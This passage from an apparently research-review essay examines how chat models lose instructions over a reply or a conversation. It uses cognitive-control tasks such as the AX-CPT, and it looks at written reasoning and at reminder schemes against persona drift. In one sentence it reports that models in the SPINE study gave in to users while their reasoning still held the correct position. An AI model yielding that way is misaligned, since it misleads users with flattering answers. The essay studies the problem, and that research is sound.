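The collapse also occurs within one reply, whereas drift occurs across many. Hu and Lewis's *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) describes a more gradual loss of an instruction. Models saw a sequence of 24 letters and had to say whether each matched the one two places back. Halfway through, Gemma 2 27B began to answer more often as if it had to compare each letter with the one just before it. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model, followed the original instruction throughout.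 Models with the same architecture can evidently either keep following a rule or switch to an easier one, at least over 24 steps.

### An AX-CPT for chat models

The AX-CPT could show more directly which mode of control a model's behavior resembles, but there seem to be no published AY and BX error rates for language models. *I'm sharing a small public release around two AX-CPT-style LLM experiments*, an online post by a developer called neuro-bot, describes two exploratory tests. The amount of context seemed to matter more than whether the model received a monitoring instruction, but the post doesn't give separate results for the four kinds of trial.

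A fuller test would put the cue in one message and the probe in a later one, with varying amounts of neutral text between them. Models have no response times comparable to people's, so researchers could record the probability that the model gives to each answer. The results would bear on drift as follows:

| Result as the gap grows | Likely explanation | Prediction about drift |
|---|---|---|
| AY errors are common at first, then fall | The cue prepares an answer, and its influence fades | Adherence falls with distance, even on requests that don't tempt the model |
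| BX errors increase | The X prompts the usual answer before the cue can correct it | Lapses occur mainly on requests that strongly invite the default reply |
| Errors of both kinds stay rare | The model looks up the cue when it needs it | Drift has another cause, such as imitation of earlier replies |

The first two results could occur together if the model no longer uses the cue to prepare an answer and also fails to use it to correct the usual one. Most X probes in the standard version call for the target answer, so a model that can see its earlier answers might also make BX errors by copying them. Running each trial in a fresh context, and then after a history of earlier trials, would show how much of the effect comes from the history.

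### Written reasoning before a reply

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, and they can restate the rule there. If the tutor writes "I must not give the answer" before responding to the student, it has retrieved the rule only when needed, as in reactive control. But the rule is then in place before the reply begins and can shape all of it, as in proactive control. Retrieving the rule while reasoning could therefore prepare the model to follow it, though only for one reply at a time.

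There is some evidence that writing helps. The models told to shift their activations shifted them much more when they could write their own text. In the CogBattery version of the letter-matching task, only the three models that reasoned first told real matches from near misses better than people did, even though none of the three had more than 14 billion parameters.

The benefit may not extend to longer exchanges. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models did better on a single-turn test of attention, but not on a multi-turn card-sorting test where the rule changes without notice. The model also has to think of the rule while it reasons, and even that may not be enough. In *SPINE*, models often gave in to the user even though their reasoning still contained the correct position.

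Patel regards reasoning as a way of avoiding the Stroop task, like a person cheating by blurring their vision so they can't read the words. This objection is fair if the aim is to measure what attention can do unaided. It matters less for instruction drift, since a teacher wants the tutor to withhold the answer, whatever method it uses.

#### Reminders before and after a lapse

Software outside the model can also act before drift appears or wait until it does. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* compared reminders sent on a fixed schedule with reminders sent only when ratings showed that the persona had drifted. Waiting for drift worked no better overall and required no fewer reminders. The study suggests that reminders triggered by drift always come late, because the drift must first become large enough to detect.

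The reminder's content mattered more. In one condition, a second model compared the persona's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote a specific correction. This slowed the later decline by 87%, far more than the fixed reminders did. However, the second model worked from the same questionnaire used to score the persona, so part of the improvement may have come from coaching on those questions.
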